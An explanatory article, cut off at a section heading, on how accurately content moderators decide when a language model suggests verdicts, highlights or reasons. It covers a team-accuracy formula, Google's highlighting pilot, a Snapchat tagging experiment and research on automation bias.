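# How accurate are human content moderators when a language model advises them?

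## What assisted review is and how its accuracy is counted

Content moderation is deciding whether online posts break a platform's rules. Software does much of this work, and people do the rest. In assisted review, a person decides on a post after, or while, seeing a model's output about it. The model is now often a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that can take a written policy and a post as input and produce a judgment with reasons. Platforms hope that this help will make moderators faster and more accurate. Whether moderators make fewer mistakes depends partly on what counts as a mistake and on whom the assisted moderators are compared with.

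### One post's path through the queue

Suppose a woman writes a comment that repeats an ethnic slur to complain that a stranger shouted it at her in the street. Automatic systems usually check the comment first. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) explains that platforms usually remove what these systems flag with high confidence immediately, while trained reviewers handle other suspected violations, users' reports and appeals. If the software flags the woman's comment with moderate confidence, or another user reports it, the comment joins the reviewers' queue.

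Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses software to settle some user reports without human review. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to evaluate individually. Meta orders posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. Posts that need context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass the hard ones to specialists.

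The moderator sees the comment with the written policy close at hand, and usually has other software tools even without a language model. Meta, for example, gives its reviewers a search function for the policy, a tool that highlights slurs according to region, and tooltips that define certain words. The moderator then decides quickly. The professionals in the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues spent about 18 seconds on a post.

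If the moderator removes the comment, its author can usually appeal. In the European Union, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding such complaints solely by automated means. How much human work this requires is debatable. Contributors to Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law forum, argue that having a person review every contested decision would be neither practical nor desirable. Some decisions are reviewed again without an appeal. According to Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, the company regularly audits a sample of decisions, partly because two reviewers can judge the same post differently when the policy is too loose.

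### Where a model can enter

In assisted review, as the term is used here, a model advises the moderator by putting information about a post on the screen before the moderator decides. The term excludes filtering the queue beforehand, when a model clears posts that look harmless, removes plain violations or changes the order. It also excludes checking afterwards, when software compares the model's verdict with the moderator's and sends disagreements to another person. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, divide these uses of models into five and warn that advice may bias people toward agreeing with the model. The phrase "human in the loop" can cover all of these uses, and Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, a review of the literature on moderation, found that its definition varies considerably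 between disciplines.

Filtering changes which posts are left for moderators. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that these are often the most complex and distressing cases. A model that is right on 95% of all posts may therefore be right on far fewer of those that reach a moderator, and only its accuracy on those posts matters for assisted review. The division of work between models and people is also changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in which people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

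Systems also differ in what they show the moderator. Here "suggestion" means anything the model shows, whether a bare verdict, highlighted words, a paragraph of reasons, or arguments for and against. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators judge some posts with no help, some with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and some with the relevant words tagged. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the rule text is a general paragraph on dehumanising speech that would fit thousands of other posts. The tagged version marks "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

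A model's verdict can be right even when its explanation is wrong. In that experiment, which used simulated suggestions, 10% of the posts broke no rule but were presented as violations. Another 10% did break a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The simulated model therefore got 90% of its verdicts and 80% of its explanations right. Below, "model accuracy" always refers to verdicts.

### The terms

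The examples in this table are invented. Several use the comment about the shouted slur, which, let us say, the policy permits.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The decision whether a post breaks a rule, and sometimes which rule | "Violation: hate speech" |
| Rationale | The model's stated reasons for its verdict | "The comment contains a slur against an ethnic group" |
| Reference label | The answer that a study counts as correct, whoever supplied it | Three senior reviewers settle on "no violation", and the researchers score everyone against that |
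| Precision | The share of posts judged violating that really are | A moderator removes 180 posts, of which 150 break a rule: 83% |
| Recall | The share of violating posts that the reviewer judges violating | The queue held 200 violating posts and the moderator caught 150: 75% |
| Overreliance | Accepting suggestions that are wrong | The model labels the comment hate speech and the moderator removes it |
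| Underreliance | Rejecting suggestions that are right | The model labels the comment harmless and the moderator removes it anyway |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, because it came from the machine | A moderator who would have left the comment up removes it because the software flagged it |
| Anchoring | A judgment pulled toward a value seen beforehand, whatever its source | A moderator who would have rated the comment's severity 2 sees an 8 and gives it a 5, and would have done the same had a colleague written the 8 |
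| Complementarity | Person and model together doing better than the better of the two alone | Moderators get 85% of posts right, the model 90%, and the two together 92% |

Most of these terms depend on a reference label, which studies get from different places. Thomas and colleagues treated the labels of Google's own raters as the truth. Calabrese and colleagues scored professionals against labels from crowd workers, and noted that this is awkward because platforms regard the professionals as the standard. Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers. The same decision could therefore count as an error in one study and as correct in another, and the label itself may be wrong.

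Precision and recall are needed because accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can be high even when a moderator misses every violation. If the queue in the table has 1,000 posts and 200 of them are violating, a moderator who removes 180 posts, 150 of them correctly, makes 30 wrongful removals and misses 50 violations. That moderator is right on 920 posts. A colleague who approved everything would still be right on 800, with a recall of zero. Accuracy also counts a wrongly removed joke and a missed death threat as equal errors, though no platform would consider them equally serious.

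A moderator who removes a comment containing a slur after the model has wrongly flagged it counts as having over-relied, even if she would have removed it unprompted. Calling it automation bias requires evidence that the flag changed her decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies of how people use AI advice. About ten looked only at whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis object that this method cannot distinguish a person who was misled from one who would have made the same mistake anyway. In 20 of the 22 studies, at least one experiment had participants decide alone, then see the advice and choose whether to revise, which records who switched. When the advice is on the screen from the start, researchers need a separate unaided group to learn what people would have decided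 without it.

### The formula

Let *p* be the share of posts on which the model's verdict matches the reference label. Let *a* be the share of those posts on which the assisted moderators are right too. Let *b* be the share of the other posts, the ones the model gets wrong, on which the moderators are right all the same. Then

team accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term is the model's right verdicts that the moderators kept, and the second is its wrong verdicts that they fixed. Subtracting *p*, the model's accuracy on its own, leaves (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *a*), which is what the people add. So the team beats the model only if

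(1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*)

that is, if people fix more errors than they introduce.

The rate of underreliance is 1 − *a*, and for yes-or-no verdicts the rate of overreliance is 1 − *b*. When moderators must also name the rule, 1 − *b* includes cases where someone rejects a wrong suggestion but then picks a different wrong rule. If the whole calculation uses only violating posts, *p* is the model's recall and the result is the team's recall.

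In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 posts, the model judges 900 correctly. Moderators overturn 3% of those correct verdicts, which loses 27 posts, and fix 30% of the model's 100 errors, which gains 30. The team is then right on 903 posts, three more than the model alone. If the moderators fixed only 20% of the errors, the team would be right on 893 posts, seven fewer than the model alone.

The margin is thin because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Each extra percentage point of needless overturning costs nine posts, while each extra point of error-fixing recovers one. With 3% overturning, the moderators break even when they fix 27% of the errors. That threshold climbs steeply as the model improves, as the same arithmetic shows for other accuracies:

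| Model right on (of 1,000) | Right verdicts lost at 3% overturning | Errors available to fix | Share of errors to fix to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 21 | 300 | 7% |
| 900 | 27 | 100 | 27% |
| 950 | 28.5 | 50 | 57% |
| 980 | 29.4 | 20 | impossible |

When the model is more than about 97% accurate, moderators who overturn 3% of its correct verdicts cannot be more accurate than the model alone, even if they catch every error. The table holds the 3% fixed, but real moderators might well overturn fewer verdicts once they learn that the model is usually right. They might also get worse at spotting its mistakes.

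The formula also shows why moderators agreeing with the model 94% of the time is a poor guide to the team's accuracy. In the example where the team wins, moderators accepted 943 suggestions, 873 right and 70 wrong, and overturned 57. The team would have scored 957 if all 57 had been model errors, and 843 if all had been correct verdicts. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a pilot study on loan decisions. If a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The range narrows as people follow the system more often, and if they always follow it, joint accuracy equals the system's own.

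### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare assisted moderators with unaided moderators, with the model alone, or with whichever of those two did better. Only the last comparison tests complementarity as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) and much other work on human-AI decisions define it.

Suppose the moderators in the invented queue would get 850 posts right unaided. With the model's suggestions, and fixing 20% of its errors, they get 893 right. A study whose only control group is unaided moderators would correctly report a gain of 43 posts. But the model alone got 900 right, so the moderators would have gained 50 posts by accepting every suggestion unread, since then *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and the team's accuracy is *p*. A gain on the first comparison therefore doesn't show how the team does on the third. We would expect that gain whenever the model is more accurate than the moderators and they mostly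 follow its suggestions, whether or not they contribute any judgment of their own.

The team can be more accurate than the model and still less accurate than the moderators would have been alone. If the team is right on 903 posts and the unaided moderators would have been right on 910, the model's advice has made the moderators less accurate.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that a person and a system together do better than either alone exactly when two inequalities hold. The first can be rearranged into the one above. The final decisions must correct more wrong answers from the system than they spoil right ones. The second is the same condition applied to the person's unaided answers. Neither requires any assumption about how people reach their decisions.

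They applied this to seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors diagnosed first alone and then with advice. In one, 21 medical professionals classified heart traces with advice from a simulated system. They were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with the advice, but the system alone was right 70% of the time. According to the published counts, the final decisions corrected 72 of the system's errors but changed 102 of its right answers to wrong ones. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real tool on clips of colorectal lesions. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with the tool, which was right 73% of the time by itself. Their final decisions corrected 1,199 of the tool's errors and changed 424 of its right answers to wrong ones. In three of the seven sets, doctors with advice were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the system alone. These cases show that advice can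 produce this result or fail to. They show little about how often each happens in content moderation, because the reviewers were doctors and several of the systems were simulated.

Most experiments don't test whether a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies that judge reliance only by whether the joint result beats the person alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI carried out largely by AI agents, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI alone. Across the full set, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Across the 171, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the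 AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

The same group's earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found a shortfall, of 0.23, across mostly older, non-generative systems. Combinations gained where people outperformed the AI and lost where the AI outperformed people. Both averages mix very different tasks, and the 2026 authors caution that experiments testing the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest.

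Moderation studies that don't report the model's accuracy on its own should be able to add it easily. If the suggestion includes a verdict, the model has already judged every post in the experiment, so researchers can score it with the same reference labels they use for the moderators, without recruiting anyone else.

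## The case that suggestions make moderators better

Supporters of assisted review point out that platforms have few trained moderators for the number of posts people report, that each post gets only seconds or minutes, and that the written rules run to many pages. A language model can process the whole policy and the whole post almost at once and mark the relevant words. The moderator then checks those words against the rule and makes the decision. Supporters expect moderators to miss less this way and get through the queue faster.

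### Scarce moderators and long policies

Thomas and colleagues described the scarcity of human moderators in terms of cost. The cost of Google's moderators, whom it calls "raters", is not public, so the team used the price of a commercial labelling service instead. The service charged $0.08 per item, on the order of 100 times the price of a model's verdict. Moderators' expertise is also limited, because rules change at short notice and a decision can depend on knowing a regional language, a local custom or a meme.

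Raters working unaided also seem to miss violations. Researchers on the Google team relabelled 500 comments that raters had already judged. They thought that 8 of the 100 comments the raters had passed broke a rule, while only 6 of the 400 the raters had marked as violations were fine. These counts are rough, because the researchers were not trained raters and could not see the surrounding conversation, but they suggest that recall has more room to improve than precision, at least on comments like these.

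Video makes moderation harder. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes raters who must find the offending segments of long videos in limited time, using many narrow rules with ambiguous definitions. A more recent survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), describes the primary objective of model-written explanations as helping moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. A model that points to the relevant clause also saves moderators from having to match a post to a complicated rulebook themselves.

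Highlighting has limits, though, because it does not tell moderators what an unfamiliar word means. When Calabrese and colleagues asked their Snapchat moderators why they were sometimes unsure in their regular work, the most common answers were slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. To resolve that uncertainty, the model has to explain the content.

### Support from critics of automation

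Some support for assisted review comes from people who distrust automated moderation. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that language models misread irony, satire and reclaimed slurs, and that they often unfairly flag posts by minorities and activists. She would still let them triage simpler cases, summarise emerging trends and offer second opinions, with people making the final decisions.

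Wisniak applies the same rule to appeals. A model could sort them but should not decide them, because if both the removal and the appeal are automated, a person might never review the case. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a web page about the research, lists help for human moderators among the most promising uses of these models, along with clearer explanations, faster appeals and the detection of systemic errors.

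Wisniak's support is conditional. She suspects that platforms ultimately want to replace moderators and cut costs, and she argues that a company concerned for their well-being would hire more of them, pay them better and involve them in designing the tools. The supporters at Google and the critics at ECNL recommend a similar screen, but Google's team wants to make scarce expertise go further, while Wisniak wants to stop platforms from removing it.

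One difficulty with the civil-society version is that a model that misreads reclaimed slurs will also misread them when it gives a second opinion. If it labels as hate speech the comment by the woman who repeated a slur shouted at her, the advice is harmless only if the moderator notices the mistake. ECNL's research consisted of a literature review, legal analysis and interviews, so it does not measure how often moderators would notice.

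### Huang's argument from legitimacy

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, makes a different case for assistance. He thinks researchers have spent too much effort on whether models reach correct verdicts. He bases his argument on a distinction between easy cases, where the post plainly breaks a rule or plainly doesn't, and hard cases, where the facts or context are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or a rule's wording contradicts its purpose.

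He argues that older and smaller classifiers are already accurate on easy cases, and are faster and cheaper than a language model. In hard cases, he argues, a higher accuracy score means little because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. He notes that 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years drew dissenting opinions. He thinks the acceptability of a decision in a hard case depends on the quality of the reasons and whether the people affected could take part.

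This leaves a language model to separate hard cases from easy ones, draft explanations, give reviewers context, and talk with users who want to contest a decision. In the workflow he proposes, older classifiers handle the settled categories, and a language model screens the contentious ones, such as hate speech, by its confidence. Moderators then receive the hard cases and the appeals. They can ask the model for background before deciding and use it to write up their reasons afterward. Experts take the cases that remain in dispute.

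That order matters for accuracy, although Huang does not present it as a safeguard. Moderators who ask what a word means still have to judge the post themselves, whereas a paragraph arguing that the post is hate speech gives them a verdict and reasons before they have judged it. Huang acknowledges that the paragraph can be wrong and still convince them. He wants moderators to be trained to use the models and to have separate sources for checking factual claims.

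Huang goes too far in dismissing accuracy, because some hard cases become easy once the moderator has a missing fact. He borrows an example from other researchers, the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may recognise a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may think of a wartime slur. Most people would agree on the verdict if they knew who was speaking and to whom. A model that mentions both meanings could therefore raise accuracy in the ordinary sense, and on the kind of post that the Snapchat moderators found difficult. Huang is right that precision and recall measure little when a case is still contested after all the facts are known. Evidence about such cases would have to come from the quality of explanations or from how users respond to them, and neither of the two main experiments on assisted review examined these.

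### Google's five ways of using a model

Thomas and colleagues describe five ways to use a model, one of which is to assist moderators. They tested the first four in the table on 50,000 English comments that Google's raters had already judged. The ranges in the table show how results varied across four policies, of which election misinformation was the easiest for the model.

| Use | What happens | Result on past comments |
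|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | The model removes harmless-looking posts from the queue and people judge the rest | It could drop 54.5% to 98.2% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violating ones |
| Rapid escalation | The model sends plain violations straight to enforcement or to the front of the queue | It could escalate 48.8% to 99.7% of violating comments at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | The model decides every post, and appeals go to someone else | It matched the raters' verdicts on 90.1% to 98.2% of comments |
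| Rater validation | The model and a rater judge the same post, and a confident disagreement brings in more raters | It disagreed with the raters on 7.4% of comments, and was sometimes the one that was right |
| Rater assistance | The model explains a possible violation, for example by highlighting passages, and the rater decides | None, because old verdicts cannot show how raters would respond to a highlight |

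The team tested assistance for raters in a pilot on a live Google queue of English-language posts that users had reported under more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports in this queue are mistaken, so most of the posts raters review break no rule.

The model was the larger of two versions of PaLM 2, which predates Google's Gemini models. The team fitted all the policies into a single prompt by shortening them and making them deliberately broad. A rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race, for example, might become a rule against mentioning a person's race at all. The model would then flag many harmless posts, and the raters would clear them.

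Raters could opt in to a feature that highlighted the model's keywords in the text of each post. The team compared the decisions these raters made in two weeks of using the highlights to those they made in the previous two weeks. Each period covered more than 500 posts. Google's existing quality-control systems supplied the reference labels. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11. The change in review time was not statistically significant.

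Both gains are large, but the rise in precision is more informative. In a separate 30-day test, the team ran the model silently alongside the normal process on 2,700 posts. At a setting that caught 95.1% of violations, it would have cleared 41.5% of the queue and flagged the other 58.5%. If a tenth of the reported posts were violating, only about one flag in six was right, and raters who removed everything the model flagged would have had very low precision. If the keyword pilot used a similar setting, the raters must have treated the highlights as places to look and rejected most of them.

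That is the division of labour its supporters describe. It would also fit the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues, in which people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI on their own. At this setting the model was far less accurate than the raters but may still have helped them.

### How far to trust the pilot

The main weakness is that the study compares two different fortnights, so the result may also reflect other changes between them, such as a news event that altered the reported posts, a policy clarification, or the raters' additional practice. Turning the highlights on for a random half of each rater's posts during the same fortnight would have ruled out most of these explanations.

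The raters were volunteers, but the team compared each rater's work with the same rater's earlier work, so the gain can't be explained just by volunteers being more skilled than their colleagues. However, people who ask for a tool may use it better than people who have it imposed on them, and may take more care while it is new. The gain could therefore be real for the volunteers and smaller for everyone else.

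The reported significance level (p < 0.001) is also hard to explain. With the queue's usual mix, 500 posts would include about 50 violations, and a nine-point rise in recall would mean catching four or five more of them. A difference that small could not reach that level in a simple comparison of proportions. Perhaps the quality-control sample contained many more violations than the queue does, or the team used a different kind of test. Thomas and colleagues don't explain this, and they don't report how many raters took part or the starting levels of recall and precision. A rise in recall from 60% to 69% would leave most of the missed violations still missed, while a rise from 90% to 99% would nearly eliminate them.

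We think the pilot gives good reason to expect that highlights can help raters in a queue like this one, but we put little weight on the exact size of the gain.

### The Snapchat study

Calabrese and colleagues ran a much more tightly controlled experiment. Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no help, 800 with the rule text and 800 with tagged words. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between moderators and rotated three sets of posts through the conditions, so that no condition always got the easier posts. They told the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and said that the platform was recording their times.

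The posts came from PLEAD, a public collection of hateful and non-hateful posts in which people had already tagged elements such as the target and the threat. The researchers used these human tags because the best published model for producing them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 53%. They reasoned that they could not learn how much good explanations help from a model that was wrong half the time. The result therefore shows the value of tags that no model available at the time could produce reliably.

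The researchers edited the simulated model's errors by hand to make them plausible. In one harmless post, the writer repeated an insult to women and told whoever had said it to shut up. The researchers deleted the tag marking the writer's disagreement, so the remaining tags made the post look like an attack.

Tagged words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post (standard error 0.32), or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. At this rate a moderator would review about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. The general rule text made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds, standard error 0.32). This makes sense for moderators who already know the policy, since the text of a rule contains no information about the post they are reviewing.

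Individual results varied widely around the average. Unaided, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest 45.03. With the tags, nine of the 25 became significantly faster, thirteen did not change significantly and three became slower. With the rule text, five became faster and seven slower.

Of the nine moderators who started with the tags, only two became significantly faster and three slowed down. Of the sixteen who saw the tags later, seven became faster and none slower. Calabrese and colleagues think that the moderators needed time at the start to adjust to unfamiliar posts, whichever condition they saw first. Nearly half of the moderators said that the posts differed from those they usually review. Because the tags came first slightly more often than the other conditions did, the average time saving may be a little too low. A study that introduces a tool to everyone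 at the same time could easily mistake the effect of this settling-in period for an effect of the tool.

Accuracy did not change significantly in either condition, even on the harmless posts tagged as violations and the hateful posts with wrong explanations. In each condition, 25 moderators judged 80 posts of each kind, giving 2,000 judgments for each comparison. If those judgments were independent, the study should have detected a drop of more than about three points. The false tags did not obviously mislead the moderators, which is the best evidence so far that experienced professionals can use a model's advice without adopting its errors.

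The moderators did not gain from the correct tags either. Every tagged post was shown as a violation, and 90% of them actually were violations, so a moderator who accepted every tag would have scored 90%. Unaided scores ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%. The lowest-scoring moderator could have gained almost 17 points by accepting every tag, but overall scores did not change.

The reference labels came from crowd workers who followed a research codebook, and the researchers then adapted the labels to fit Snapchat's policy. For instance, they reclassified some threats against people outside the protected groups, which the codebook did not treat as hate speech but the platform forbids. Some of the remaining "errors" may be cases in which the moderator applied Snapchat's rules correctly. If so, the advice could have improved the moderators' judgment without raising their score.

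Afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators said they preferred the tags, two preferred the rule text and two had no preference. Fifteen said they had used the tags consistently, eight had used them only when in doubt and two had ignored them. Only two said they had used the rule text consistently, while twenty had looked at it when in doubt. Many more moderators liked the tags than worked measurably faster with them. Moderators complained that some tags were wrong and that they had to read the whole post for context anyway, which probably limits how much time any highlighting can save.

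### Why one found accuracy and the other speed

Google's highlights improved accuracy but saved no detectable time, while Snapchat's tags saved time but did not change accuracy. Much of this difference comes from how the studies were set up.

The Snapchat and Google results on time may not conflict. Snapchat's moderators made about 20,000 judgments in each condition, and the estimated time saving still had a standard error of 0.32 seconds. With only 500 posts on each side and similar variation between posts, the standard error would be about 2 seconds. Google's pilot could easily have missed the 1.34 seconds that Snapchat's moderators saved. Its finding of "no significant change" is compatible with a saving of that size, no saving, or a small loss.

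The queues were also nearly opposites. About nine in ten posts in Google's queue broke no rule, and a violation could fall under any of more than 20 policies. Raters there have to find something rare, and a highlight can draw their attention to a phrase they would otherwise miss. In the Snapchat experiment, nine in ten posts broke a rule, and hate speech was the only subject. The moderators had little to search for, so the tags could help them confirm a violation sooner but could seldom reveal one they would have missed.

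The scoring also differed. Google judged its raters with its own quality-control systems, presumably under the policies the raters were applying, so an improvement had a good chance of showing up in the scores. Snapchat's moderators were scored against reference labels that other people had made under different rules. Instructions may also have mattered, since Snapchat's moderators knew that the platform was timing them.

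None of this proves that the gain in accuracy at Google was real. The gain appeared in a before-and-after study, and the randomised experiment at Snapchat found no such gain. Highlights may only speed people up slightly, and something else may have improved at Google that fortnight. However, the Snapchat experiment had few chances to detect better recall, for the reasons above. Settling the matter would take a randomised trial in a queue where violations are rare.

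Suggestions save too little time to ease a shortage of moderators much. Saving 7.4% of the time per post lets the same moderators review about 8% more posts. In Google's silent test, pre-filtering would have removed 41.5% of the queue but missed about one violation in twenty. A platform that mainly wants to save labour therefore has more reason to take posts away from moderators than to advise them. The case for advice depends on better decisions, and the evidence that it improves them is a single uncontrolled pilot.

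### Trials with current models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no trial in which professional moderators reviewed posts with suggestions from a current model. Google's paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, but its pilot used PaLM 2. The Snapchat study used no model. Newer models may well choose better words to highlight and explain those choices better, but no public study has measured their effect on moderators' decisions.

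Recent experiments address the question only indirectly. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested a tool that protects moderators by hiding the target of a hateful comment or paraphrasing the offensive words. The tool changes what moderators read but doesn't suggest a verdict. Average accuracy was 79% in the control group and between 75% and 80% in the three groups that used versions of the tool, with no significant difference. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studies model-written explanations for people reporting illegal posts, a step that comes before review.

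*ComplLLM* (2026) comes closest to testing whether moderators do better with a verdict or with information that could change one. Its preregistered experiment asked participants to judge whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot was toxic. Each participant worked under four conditions, in varying order. One gave only an AI system's toxic-or-not label, and another gave short explanations from a model trained to add information that existing decisions had missed. But judging whether a chatbot's reply is toxic differs from applying a platform's written rules to a reported post while others wait in a queue.

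## The case that suggestions spread the model's mistakes

Critics of assisted review doubt its supporters' assumption that moderators will check the model's suggestions. They expect a moderator who reads the model's verdict before forming her own to accept it without looking for another, so the model's errors would become the platform's decisions. The platform could still truthfully tell the user who posted the content that a human reviewed it, even if that person's judgment made no difference.

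A model's mistake can survive an appeal. Suppose the model labels as hate speech the comment by the woman who repeated a slur shouted at her. A moderator accepts the label and removes the comment, and she appeals. If the second reviewer sees the same label and reasons, that reviewer may accept them too, and perhaps neither person will have considered what she meant. The European ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means would do little for her, because a person made each decision.

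Advice from a shared model may also change the kind of mistakes moderators make. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on data labelling in which people who corrected a machine's labels left errors that followed a pattern, while the errors of people who labelled from scratch were closer to random. A second reviewer will often catch a random mistake, because he is unlikely to make the same one. If the same model advises both reviewers, the second is much more likely to repeat a mistake that the first took from the model.

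### How a suggestion could end the search

The proposed mechanism starts with anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People estimating something start from a value they have just seen and tend to adjust too little. If the woman's comment is already labeled "hate speech", a moderator may start by asking whether the label could be right, instead of working out who is speaking and why, as they would have to without a label. The slur then makes it easy to answer yes.

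When a model suggests a label, rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. The moderator has to find the fact that makes it wrong, check the rule's exceptions and perhaps choose a different rule, all in the seconds she has for each post. Survey researchers had a similar problem when one person checked the codes another had given to respondents' answers. Beck and colleagues borrow four tendencies from that literature: people save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, are less critical of sources they like, and assume an answer has some logic behind it even when it is a mistake.

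A written rationale makes moderators even more likely to accept the model's verdict. A colleague who writes a clear paragraph citing the right clause has usually read the post closely, so readers learn to take good prose as a sign of careful work. A language model can write the same kind of paragraph for a wrong verdict. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that people mistake polish for reliability and read unhedged statements as confident. Highlighted keywords give moderators a place to start but no verdict or reasons, which may be why Google's pilot showed no sign of this harm.

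### Research on older machines

Psychologists studied the problem long before language models, in people who worked with cockpit systems, monitoring equipment and diagnostic software. They distinguish two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines in its review of that work. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a moderator removes the woman's comment because the model labelled it hate speech. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Suppose the model highlights an insult in the first line of a long post but not a veiled threat at the end. A moderator who judges the insult permissible and approves the post without reading on makes an error of omission.

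The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, describes both kinds of error among users of older automated systems in aviation and task monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military traced the problem to how people allocate attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention and spend less of it on whatever they expect the machine to handle. Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review that wrong advice from clinical software led to errors of commission, and that the presentation of the advice and the effort of checking it both contributed.

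Too many false alarms have the opposite effect, leading users to ignore the system, a response researchers call disuse. In a queue like Google's, where most flags may be wrong, moderators could be more likely to dismiss a correct flag than to accept a false one.

Experiments on moderation have focused on errors of commission. The Snapchat study, for example, could test whether false tags misled moderators. It could not test whether moderators overlooked violations the model had missed, because it presented no post as harmless.

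### GPT-3's explanations of hateful tweets

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested whether a model's reasons could change people's minds about hateful posts. They took 100 tweets from a public collection in which three people had labelled each tweet, choosing 25 tweets each with zero, one, two and three votes for "hateful". They had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, explain why each tweet was hateful and also why it was not, so one of the two explanations always contradicted the majority label. Because the researchers requested these errors, the experiment does not show how often GPT-3 would have made them otherwise.

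The raters were 2,400 US crowd workers with no particular training in moderation. Three people rated each tweet in each of eight conditions, which works out at one tweet per person. They used a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

| What raters saw | Average score, tweets labelled normal | Average score, tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Reasons why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
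| Reasons why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step-by-step reasons why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step reasons why it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both sets of reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Both sets, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Background only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

Short explanations for the wrong verdict moved scores in the wrong direction by a statistically significant 0.48 points on normal tweets and 0.39 on hateful ones. Step-by-step explanations for the wrong verdict moved scores much less, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a long, strained argument for a false conclusion looks unsound. When raters saw reasons for both verdicts side by side, their average scores stayed close to those of unaided raters.

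One of the tweets suggested banning the Nazis before worrying about what its author posted. Three people who saw no explanation scored it 2, 2 and 4. Three who read GPT-3's reasons for the label "hateful", which included the claim that the tweet played down Nazi ideology, scored it 4, 1 and 4. The majority judgment changed from harmless to hateful.

For tweets labelled normal, raters scored the short reasons for the wrong answer, "hateful", above the short reasons for "not hateful" on fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness (3.49 to 3.14 for soundness). However, some of these tweets contained slurs, and unaided raters already put the group slightly above the middle of the scale. Many participants may therefore have disagreed with the original label rather than been persuaded by a bad argument.

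The background condition is relevant to Huang's proposal that moderators ask a model for context before deciding. The researchers asked GPT-3 for a tweet's context without telling it which verdict to support, yet the average score of normal tweets fell from 3.16 to 2.82. Many of GPT-3's texts only summarised the tweet, so they are a poor test of useful background. But the drop suggests that a neutral request can still produce text that changes people's judgments.

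Wang and colleagues are best known for reporting that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who saw none. Two panels of three will sometimes disagree even when neither sees an explanation, especially about tweets chosen because earlier annotators had split. If each rater's chance of calling a tweet hateful equaled the share of the three earlier annotators who did so, two panels without explanations would disagree on 38% of the split tweets and none of the unanimous ones, or 19% overall. The experiment had no second panel without explanations, so the 20% could be mostly noise. The shifts in average scores are better evidence, because random disagreement would not consistently move scores toward whatever the explanation argued.

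### The cost of correcting an error

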